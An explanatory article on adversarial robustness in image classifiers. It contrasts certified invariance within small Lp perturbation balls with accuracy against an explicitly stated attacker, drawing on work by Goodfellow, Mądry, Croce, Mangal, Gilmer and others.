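# What adversarial robustness should aim for: invariance to small perturbations or accuracy under a defined threat model

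## How robustness came to mean resistance to small changes

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can label nearly every ordinary test photograph correctly and still fail on almost all of them after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. This weakness matters wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer, as in malware detection or face recognition. The field's usual score is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which no such small change causes an error. Researchers disagree about whether a high score is the right goal, and part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of one term.

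### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) introduced the broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has deliberately built to make a model err. Ian Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) described three consequences of this definition. First, an attacker need not start from a clean picture. Goodfellow counted his own phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. Second, the standard for judging errors is the right answer rather than human perception, since people fall for illusions too. Third, an adversarial example may fail to fool its target. Otherwise the error rate on such examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare models.

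In the narrower and more common sense, an adversarial example is a slightly changed copy of an input that the model handled correctly. This usage persists in recent work. The medical-imaging paper *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) defines adversarial examples as small, often imperceptible modifications of correctly classified data. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes robustness itself as the stability of a prediction under small perturbations, without mentioning whether the prediction is correct.

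### From a surprise to a standard test

The narrow meaning of robustness came first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption that a good network should not change its answer after a tiny change to an image, since such a change does not normally alter what the image shows. They chose a wrong label for each picture and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They succeeded on every sample they tried. In one set, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

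Random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation, that many small changes add up, and introduced most of the later test. If a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can move every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With thousands of values, this increase can be large even though no single value has moved by more than $\epsilon$. The paper's attack based on this idea, the fast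 gradient sign method, computes in one pass which direction is harmful for each pixel and moves every pixel that way by the full $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. For a network of the same kind trained on such altered images, the rate was 17.9%.

That training needed labels for the altered images, and no human supplied them. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used what they called a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". This shortcut explains much of why the narrow meaning prevailed. To score a model on arbitrary hostile inputs, a person has to label each one, which Goodfellow later noted is slow and expensive. If the attacker may only make small changes to labeled images, a computer can do all the scoring.

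Security research on spam and malware had worked with other kinds of attacker for years. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues write that the new literature on small perturbations developed mostly without close connection to that older work. They prefer the broad definition and object to the narrow rules as a model of real attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had already given the small-change version of robustness an exact mathematical form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

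### Norms, the ball and the budget

"Small" needs a measure of size. The usual choice is an Lp norm, which turns a list of changes $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into one number:

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n} |r_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 2$, the $L_p$ distance between two images is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit, it becomes the largest change to any one pixel value, which is the L-infinity norm. The perturbation ball around an image is the set of all images within a fixed distance of it. That distance is the ball's radius, called the budget and written $\epsilon$.

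CIFAR-10, the most common test bed, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard L-infinity budget is 8/255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels. If every value changes by the full 8 levels, the L2 length of the change is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also ranks models under an L2 budget of 0.5. Neither budget's set of allowed changes contains the other, because the L2 budget excludes the change of length 1.74 but lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

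Goodfellow's case for the L-infinity norm rests on an example from MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 legible, but its L2 length is 4.8, while the closest pair of a 4 and a 9 is only 2.83 apart. An L2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise is therefore also large enough to include a change of digit. Under the L-infinity norm, the noise measures 0.3 and the nearest different digit is 0.76 away, so a ball can include the noise without including a different digit.

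The reason for choosing a particular budget has changed over time. Goodfellow and colleagues began from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. The CIFAR-10 budget is eight times larger and rests on a weaker claim, which Croce and colleagues make for their thresholds, that the true label should stay the same for every change within the budget. Goodfellow calls it a misconception that the perturbations ought to be imperceptible, and would make the budget as large as possible without changing the true label, to test the model on more of the space of possible images.

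Two images can also look almost the same but be far apart in pixel values. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel replaces each value with its neighbour's. Along any sharp edge, the two values differ by far more than 8, and a single such difference puts the shifted image outside the ball. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy and found that none of the copies fell within the usual Lp limits.

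### The robust error

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single quantity for training to make small:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x, y)$ is an image and its label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary data. The change $\delta$ is a list of amounts to add to the image's values, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes, which in the standard test is the ball of radius 8/255. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output departs from the label $y$. The formula finds the highest loss that a permitted change can cause on each image, then averages those losses over all images.

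If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\rho$ is the share of images on which some permitted change causes an error, and $1 - \rho$ is the robust accuracy. If $S$ contains only zero change, $\rho$ is the ordinary error rate and $1 - \rho$ is the clean accuracy.

The formula also includes a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. The goal is any wrong label, and the permitted actions are the members of $S$. Because the maximum runs over every permitted change, the attacker effectively has complete knowledge of the model. This appealed to Mądry and colleagues because earlier defences had aimed at particular attacks, and a new attack could undo them. A model with a robust error of zero would withstand every attack limited to the permitted changes, including attacks nobody had invented yet.

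### Finding the worst change, or proving there is none

Computing the maximum loss exactly is infeasible for a large network. With 17 possible levels for each value, the ball around one CIFAR-10 image can hold $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the ball by following the slope of the loss. It starts at a random point and computes, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. It moves every value one step in the direction that increases the loss, brings any value more than 8 levels from the original back to that limit (the "projection"), and repeats. The search can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is lower than the highest in the ball. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered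 tightly, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current model, since each update changes it, then replaces the images with the altered copies, keeps the original labels and updates the parameters. Using seven steps of 2 levels each on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same design had reached 95.2% clean accuracy. At large budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack resisted that attack but not PGD, and some networks that were too small for the task gave every image the same label.

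A robust accuracy figure such as 45.8% depends on the attack used to measure it. The same network scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method and 50.0% against seven-step PGD, so a poorly chosen attack makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the usual loss function. When a model's confidence in the right label comes close to 100%, the computed gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even if an error lies nearby. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that still gives a usable gradient when confidence is extreme. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer,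 and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. Even so, AutoAttack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. For one model on which it had left 18.5%, Croce and colleagues reached 7.4% by restarting the random search 30 times, and they encourage adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

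When an attack fails, either the ball contains no error or the search missed one. A certificate is a proof that the ball contains none. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives one simple method. Suppose a model's score for the right label leads every rival score by at least 3, and it can be proved that no lead shrinks by more than 4 per unit of L2 distance. Within a distance of 0.5, a lead can then shrink by at most 2, so the right label stays on top everywhere in the ball. The true rate of shrinkage may be well below 4, so an image without a certificate may still be safe. Some methods can always determine whether the ball contains an error, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that the problem is NP-complete for deep networks and that these methods have difficulty scaling to modern ones. Attacks give an upper bound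 on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. The bounds are sometimes close. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, the lower bound from proofs was 93.32% and the upper bound from AutoAttack was 93.96%.

### Three choices in one formula

Adopting robust error as the target means deciding which changes count, which answer is correct after the change, and whether to judge a model by its worst case or its average.

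The set $S$ defines which changes the attacker may make. It does not mathematically have to be a ball, and Mądry and colleagues called for richer notions of similarity. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) let the attacker choose how far to rotate and shift an image instead of choosing new pixel values. For malware, where pixel distance is meaningless, Goodfellow suggested allowing changes to the code that preserve what the program does.

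The label $y$ belongs to the original image $x$, but the model has to classify $x + \delta$. Using the same label for both is harmless as long as no permitted change can alter what the image shows. But if each value may move by more than half its range, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, as Mądry and colleagues observed of an earlier paper's budget. The formula would then require two different answers for the same grey square, "7" if it began as a 7 and "4" if it began as a 4, which no classifier can give. One could instead score the model against the correct label for the changed image, but someone would have to supply that label. Mangal and colleagues define local robustness without labels, requiring the model's answer throughout the ball to match its own answer at the centre, whether or not that answer is correct.

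The formula takes the worst case over changes to each image, then averages over images. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows how much using the worst case matters. It tested modern vision models on one-pixel shifts, and the most accurate model gave a consistent answer just under 85% of the time when the shift was random, but under 63% when an adversary chose it from the same set. A worst-case score suits an attacker who can search for the one shift that works. Random camera movement involves no such search, and for natural corruptions of that sort Croce and colleagues rank models by average accuracy.

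The question is whether a model should keep its answer fixed throughout a small ball around each input or answer correctly whatever a realistic attacker might submit. Researchers can state the first goal exactly and sometimes prove that a model meets it. The second is closer to what people want from a model but much harder to write down.

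## The case for invariance to small perturbations

The fullest defence of requiring a model's output to stay the same throughout the ball of small perturbations around an input comes from Mangal and colleagues, who conceded in 2023 that practitioners were deploying vulnerable models anyway and that few had adopted certified defences. They start from two objections to the ball as a model of an attacker. It is too narrow, because real attackers need not stay inside it, and too generous, because it lets an attacker set every input value at will. They reply that stability within the ball is a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. Someone who accepts both objections could still want a model to meet that requirement.

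### A minimum requirement

Suppose a website filters uploaded pictures and anyone may upload any file. An uploader can make every change in the ball of small perturbations, and many others, so a filter that fails inside the ball fails against that uploader. This is true whether or not real uploaders make small changes.

This inference holds only if the attacker can make any perturbation in the ball. Someone who glues a patch to a road sign can't, because they don't control each pixel the camera records. Mangal and colleagues' own examples of physical attacks include such patches, as well as eyeglasses that defeat face recognition. Both make large changes to a limited area, so a model could pass the test in the ball and still fail on them. For these attackers, failure in the ball suggests that the model may be vulnerable but doesn't prove it.

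A newer version of the argument does not assume an attacker. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats an adversarial perturbation as the worst case of ordinary noise. A proof of robustness covers every disturbance up to a stated size, including those that the builders of a safety-critical system did not test. The argument therefore applies to cameras and medical scanners that nobody is attacking. It is also weaker, because without an attacker the proof protects against something very unlikely. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that chance rarely produces a harmful perturbation unless the perturbation is large.

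Mangal and colleagues also doubt that larger models and datasets alone will meet the requirement. A model trained on more ordinary data learns more about ordinary inputs, but adversarial examples are, almost by design, missing from that data.

### Why a norm

People want a model to keep its answer whenever a change to the input preserves its meaning. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can state this condition in a form that permits proof. One could train a second network to classify whether two images mean the same thing, but that network would be as opaque as the first, and an attacker might fool both at once, so a proof that relied on it would be worthless. An Lp distance is a crude measure of similarity in meaning, but anyone can compute it and no attacker can make the calculation come out wrong.

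The claim about proof is a little too strong, because it is possible to prove robustness under a learned distance. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that Voráček and Hein (2022) certified a CIFAR-10 classifier under LPIPS, a distance that a neural network computes to approximate human judgements of similarity. Their model had 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. The objection still stands in one respect, since nobody has proved that the distance matches human judgement on images designed to exploit it.

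Methods built for Lp norms can be adapted to other changes, which is why Mangal and colleagues call Lp robustness the bedrock for other kinds. A rotated photograph usually lies outside the pixel ball, but a single number, the angle, describes the rotation, and the angles from −10 to 10 degrees form a one-dimensional ball. Researchers can therefore use adapted versions of these methods to prove that a model's answer stays constant over that interval. The same approach works for other transformations with a few adjustable parameters. Brau and colleagues describe how Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended certification to text, with certificates that cover a number of edits instead of a pixel distance.

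In each case, someone still has to specify the family of changes in advance, and a proof of robustness to rotation doesn't guarantee robustness to blur. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that training for Lp robustness can improve resistance to other changes, but they give no figures for the size of the effect.

### What certified accuracy guarantees

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. It is measured on clean data, but Mangal and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, it is also a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the budget.

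One assumption is class separation: inputs with different true labels lie at least twice the budget apart. Writing $F^*(x)$ for the true label of $x$, the condition for any two inputs that can occur in the data is

$$F^*(x) \neq F^*(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \|x - x'\|_p \geq 2\epsilon$$

The factor of two keeps the balls around differently labelled inputs from overlapping, so no point needs two labels. With the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, two photographs from different classes need to differ by only 16 levels in a single colour value. This requirement is weak, and Mangal and colleagues cite measurements showing that standard datasets meet it.

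The other assumption is that the true label is constant within each ball. Separation allows this but does not guarantee it, because it concerns only the inputs that occur in the data. A photograph of a cat may be far from any photograph of a dog, and the true label may still change at some unnatural image close to the cat photograph.

Let $F(x)$ be the model's answer, and let the attacker choose a change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ for each input by any rule whatever. The proof then runs:

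$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[F(x+\delta) = F^*(x+\delta)] &= \Pr[F(x+\delta) = F^*(x)] \\
&\geq \Pr[F(x+\delta') = F^*(x) \text{ for every permitted } \delta'] \\
&\geq \text{certified accuracy}
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the first line is the chance that the model gives the right answer for the input it actually receives, which is what a user cares about. The equality replaces the true label of the altered input with that of the original, which requires the true label to be constant in each ball. The second line replaces the actual attacker with the worst possible one. The last line follows because a correct, certified answer at $x$ remains the model's answer everywhere in the ball.

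If the true label isn't constant within the ball, the equality can fail. For example, the ball around a handwritten 7 might contain a legible 1, while the model provably answers "7" throughout. The image counts towards certified accuracy, yet an attacker who submits the 1 gets a wrong answer. Accuracy under attack is still at least the certified accuracy minus the share of certified images whose true label changes somewhere in the ball. The size of that share at the budgets in use is an empirical question, and the larger it is, the less informative the theorem is.

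The theorem applies to the whole distribution of inputs, while researchers measure only a sample, but the difference matters little. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error) implies with 95% confidence that the true figure is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured one.

A certifier can also run after deployment, with the model declining to answer whenever the proof fails. If an attacker changes an input within the perturbation budget and the model still answers, its answer is the same as for the original input. This guarantee needs no assumption about true labels, but it is weaker because the shared answer may be wrong. An attacker can also make the model less useful by submitting inputs that it will decline.

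### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

Proving that an already trained network is robust is slow. Mangal and colleagues mention methods that could take five minutes per image on a small network and still leave a fifth of the images undecided. It is faster to build the network so that its robustness is easy to prove.

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs. For a network that passes its input through a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is a valid bound for the whole network. This bound is usually much too high in an ordinary network. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no change to the input is stretched by every layer. Designers therefore hold each layer's constant to 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector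 without changing its length. The product is then 1 for any number of layers.

The certificate is then the one in Zhao's example, the top label's lead divided by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. If the top label has score $F_y$ and the best rival has score $F_j$, the certified radius under the L2 norm is

$$r = \frac{F_y - F_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because the top score can fall while another class's score rises. One ordinary run of the network gives both scores, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

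Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 points, but an adverse change of length 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only $0.24 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 0.34 points. Judging robustness from a lead therefore requires knowing how fast the lead can shrink. A network with a constant of 1 can still have certificates close to zero if its leads are small, so training has to reward large leads as well as right answers.

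### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can turn almost any classifier into a certified one without access to its internals. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, uses the classifier to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original classifier.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard radius as $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If $p$ falls to 0.90, the radius falls to 0.64. The formula works because a small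 change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ cannot change faster than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the original classifier does.

The guarantee is statistical because $p$ is estimated from a finite number of votes. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, so even from a unanimous vote they could conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.9993. This caps the radius at 1.6 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify.

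The best results have come from removing noise before classification. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns by cleaning up noisy pictures, cleans each copy, and an ordinary pretrained classifier then labels it. But the cleaned picture can differ noticeably from the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the diffusion model's worst mistakes and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

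### How much researchers can certify

Among Lipschitz methods, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the strongest recent scores. They replaced the usual image filters with operations that only shift features sideways, which cannot stretch distances, and trained networks of up to two billion parameters. Among smoothing methods, the one from Sun and colleagues still does worse at several radii on ImageNet than one of their baselines, a diffusion-based method with fixed noise.

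| Data | L2 budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing baseline, Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% |
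| ImageNet | 1.5 | Smoothing baseline, Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 34.8% |

At a CIFAR-10 budget of 0.75, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% with smoothing.

These are real achievements, but the budgets are tiny. An L2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 levels. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, that is about two-thirds of a level each, less than the smallest step the file format can record. The usual L-infinity test lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, so the 81.7% here is not comparable with robust accuracy on that test. The CIFAR-10 scores in the table also depended on extra training images from a diffusion model. Without them, the best certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues report at 36/255 is 73.2%.

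Smoothing certifies larger changes on ImageNet than Lipschitz certificates do, but it takes more computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 standard ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours of GPU time. Researchers typically test on 1% of the images instead. A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network, so it is more practical for checking inputs after deployment.

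Mangal and colleagues value certificates mainly because they would end the contest in which each new attack breaks the last defence. A correct proof does end it for attacks within the budget, but the software that issues the proof can be wrong. Brau and colleagues recount how Tobler and colleagues, while formally verifying a certifier, found flaws in an earlier program, which could certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which attacks succeeded. Even a certifier that is correct on paper can issue false certificates, because computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary images at standard budgets.

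Smoothing can introduce its own error when a system discards some of the noisy copies. Suppose it discards nine-tenths of them as unreliable, and one label wins 90% of the rest. Only 9% of all copies support that label, so it is wrong to put 0.9 into the formula. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found label changes inside radii computed this way for a publicly released filter. Errors like these can be corrected. Murray bounds the rounding error separately, and Khilji and colleagues count the discarded copies. Correcting such errors is better than having to search for attacks nobody has imagined, but a certificate deserves the same scrutiny as any other security software.

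### Unsound concepts or useful signals?

The remaining argument is that a model whose answers change under small perturbations has not learned the right concepts. Mangal and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from Leino in which a classifier calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls may well appear with dogs in the training data, but no person would identify a dog that way, so the model relies on an unsound concept. An adversarial perturbation is meaningless to people, so a model whose answer it changes must be using something that should not affect the decision, and would be doing so even if nobody ever attacked it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* argued similarly in 2026 that a model that responds to imperceptible changes is not interpretable, because its behaviour does not follow features that people recognise.

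The main challenge comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as a function $\phi$ that scores each label for a given input. A feature is useful if its average score for the correct label is high enough, and robustly useful if the average stays high after the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)_y\big] \geq \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S} \phi(x+\delta)_y\Big] \geq \gamma$$

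They claim that many features are predictive but fragile. Training a model only for accuracy rewards it for using these features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiments behind this claim. In one, an attack slightly alters every training image until a network assigns it to the next class on the list, and the image then receives that label. In CIFAR-10, for example, pictures of cats are labelled "deer". To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set classifies ordinary, correctly labelled test images better than chance. The images labelled "deer" visibly show only cats, so the small alterations must have carried information about real deer.

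At least some perturbations are informative about the label even though they are meaningless to people, so "meaningless noise" is the wrong description of them. This does not quite refute the argument, because Leino's tennis ball is also predictive and Leino still counted it as unsound. But it does change the kind of fault in question. A model that uses fragile signals departs from how people classify, but it has made no statistical mistake. Whether that departure is a defect depends on whether the model needs to agree with people on unusual inputs or only to be right on ordinary ones. In a security setting, agreement on unusual inputs matters a great deal.

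Crawford and colleagues then show that fragile features explain only some adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered image also shifts the copies' outputs, the attack has probably used a signal in the data that all of them learned. If their outputs hardly change, the attack has found a flaw peculiar to one network, which they call an adversarial bug. Under the small random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time, while images built not to fool the other copies went back to their correct label about 86% of the time.

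The case for invariance is clearest for bugs, because they carry no information about the label and removing them loses nothing useful. On an ordinary network, weak attacks relied on bugs for a sizeable share of their successes, while stronger attacks mostly used fragile features. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small budgets, and on CIFAR-10 an attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to exploit predictive features in the adversarially trained model.

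Networks can be sensitive to small perturbations before they have learned anything. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for a broad class of untrained networks with random weights, a single small step along the gradient flips a yes-or-no answer with probability at least 0.95. The step's size is typically of the order of the length of the input vector divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The proof does not explain why trained networks fail, but it does mean that sensitivity to small changes is not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned the wrong thing.

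### Side benefits

Defenders of invariance to small perturbations also point to advantages unrelated to attacks. Mangal and colleagues list better transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), better behaviour on unfamiliar data, and more interpretable predictions. They cite studies that found each benefit but give no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from the list how large a benefit to expect.

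The evidence on interpretability concerns the input gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the output and can serve as an explanation of the model's answer. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* (2026) reports that Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) penalised large input gradients during training. Their models were more resistant to adversarial examples made for other networks, their gradients were easier to interpret, and human judges found their remaining errors more plausible than those of other defended models. The 2026 paper's own experiments combine a network trained for a low Lipschitz constant with a classifier that compares each input with stored examples. On MNIST, the combination kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.20, while nearly all the networks without the Lipschitz constraint failed. This result is evidence of robustness, while the interpretability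 comes from the design, which lets a user look at the stored example that decided the answer.

Mangal and colleagues suggest that invariance could also make whole systems safer. In studies of vision-guided machines, models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where their answers were stable, and more accurate vision allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine. This is a correlation, and it may arise because models tend to give stable and correct answers on easy images. It still suggests a practical use for certificates when there is no attacker, since a machine could slow down or ask for help if an answer is uncertified.

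## Accuracy against a stated attacker as the target

Security researchers start by asking who wants the model to fail and what that person can do. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that most papers on defences had skipped this step. Well over fifty of those papers used the standard rules, under which the attacker can change a randomly drawn input by up to a set Lp distance. They knew of no applied work that had tried to secure a real system under these rules. Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had helped introduce the rules in 2014. According to the 2018 paper, he and his earlier co-authors had meant small perturbations as a "toy problem" that would be easy to score, and had hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

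### What a threat model has to state

An attacker may want to cause one particular error or any error at all. Someone who wants to pass as a named employee needs a face recognition system to give that employee's name, while someone on a watchlist only needs to be identified as someone else. The attacker may know every parameter of the model or see only its answers, and the number of answers may be limited. The permitted actions include choosing the starting point, as a spammer does when writing an email, whereas the standard rules select it at random.

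Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds the model, the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. If the defender moves first, the attacker can fit each input to the finished model, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Several published detectors of adversarial examples worked only when the attacker moved first, and other researchers broke them by fitting attacks to the finished detectors. The game may also repeat. Spammers and filter designers continually adapt to each other, so a filter that works for a few months can still be worth having.

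With $F$ and $F^*$ again standing for the model's answer and the true label, one way to write the resulting target is

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \Pr\big[F(a(x)) = F^*(a(x))\big]$$

where $x$ is the starting point, $a$ is a strategy that turns it into the submitted input, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of strategies open to the attacker, given their knowledge, their queries and their permitted actions. Standard robust accuracy is a special case. There, $\mathcal{A}$ contains every rule for adding a change within the budget, and the label of $x$ stands in for the label of $a(x)$. In the general case nobody can list $\mathcal{A}$ completely, and somebody has to judge the true label of whatever the attacker submits.

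### Five sets of permitted actions

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit and look for a real product or service to match each kind.

| Permitted input | Restriction on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A person can't tell the result from the given starting input | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The result still shows the same content as the given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
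| Non-suspicious input | The input looks or sounds genuine to a person | Walking past cameras and guards in disguise while on a watchlist |
| Content-constrained input | The input carries some required payload | Spam that delivers an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case for the top row. Stealth often helps an attacker, who may keep an attack going for longer or deny it afterwards. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can usually succeed with a visible one, or with a different starting point. One possible case was a number plate altered to defeat traffic cameras, since its owner would want it to look normal to the police. They answered that a driver who received a ticket by mistake could contest it, and a person would then check the photograph. A clear spray that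 overexposes the plate in photographs would prevent that person from reading it too.

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) disputes the usual argument for requiring indistinguishability, which is that somebody would notice a visible change and report it. Borji replies that nobody watches a system that checks millions of faces, and that an attacker can wait until no one is looking. The argument fails even in the watchlist example, where guards are present, because they judge whether a face looks real and have no undisguised original to compare it with.

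### Stop signs, malware and pirated video

Papers on defences often cite a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Researchers had done this with stickers, which were plainly visible and took skill to design. An attacker who wants a crash could cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light. The perturbation ball excludes these three attacks and most sticker attacks. It also assumes that the attacker can control every pixel the camera records, which someone altering a sign cannot do.

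When a stop sign has fallen, a classifier that sees only an empty kerb is right to report no stop sign, but the car may still crash. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that those designers would want a classifier that reads ordinary signs less accurately in exchange for stability under tiny changes.

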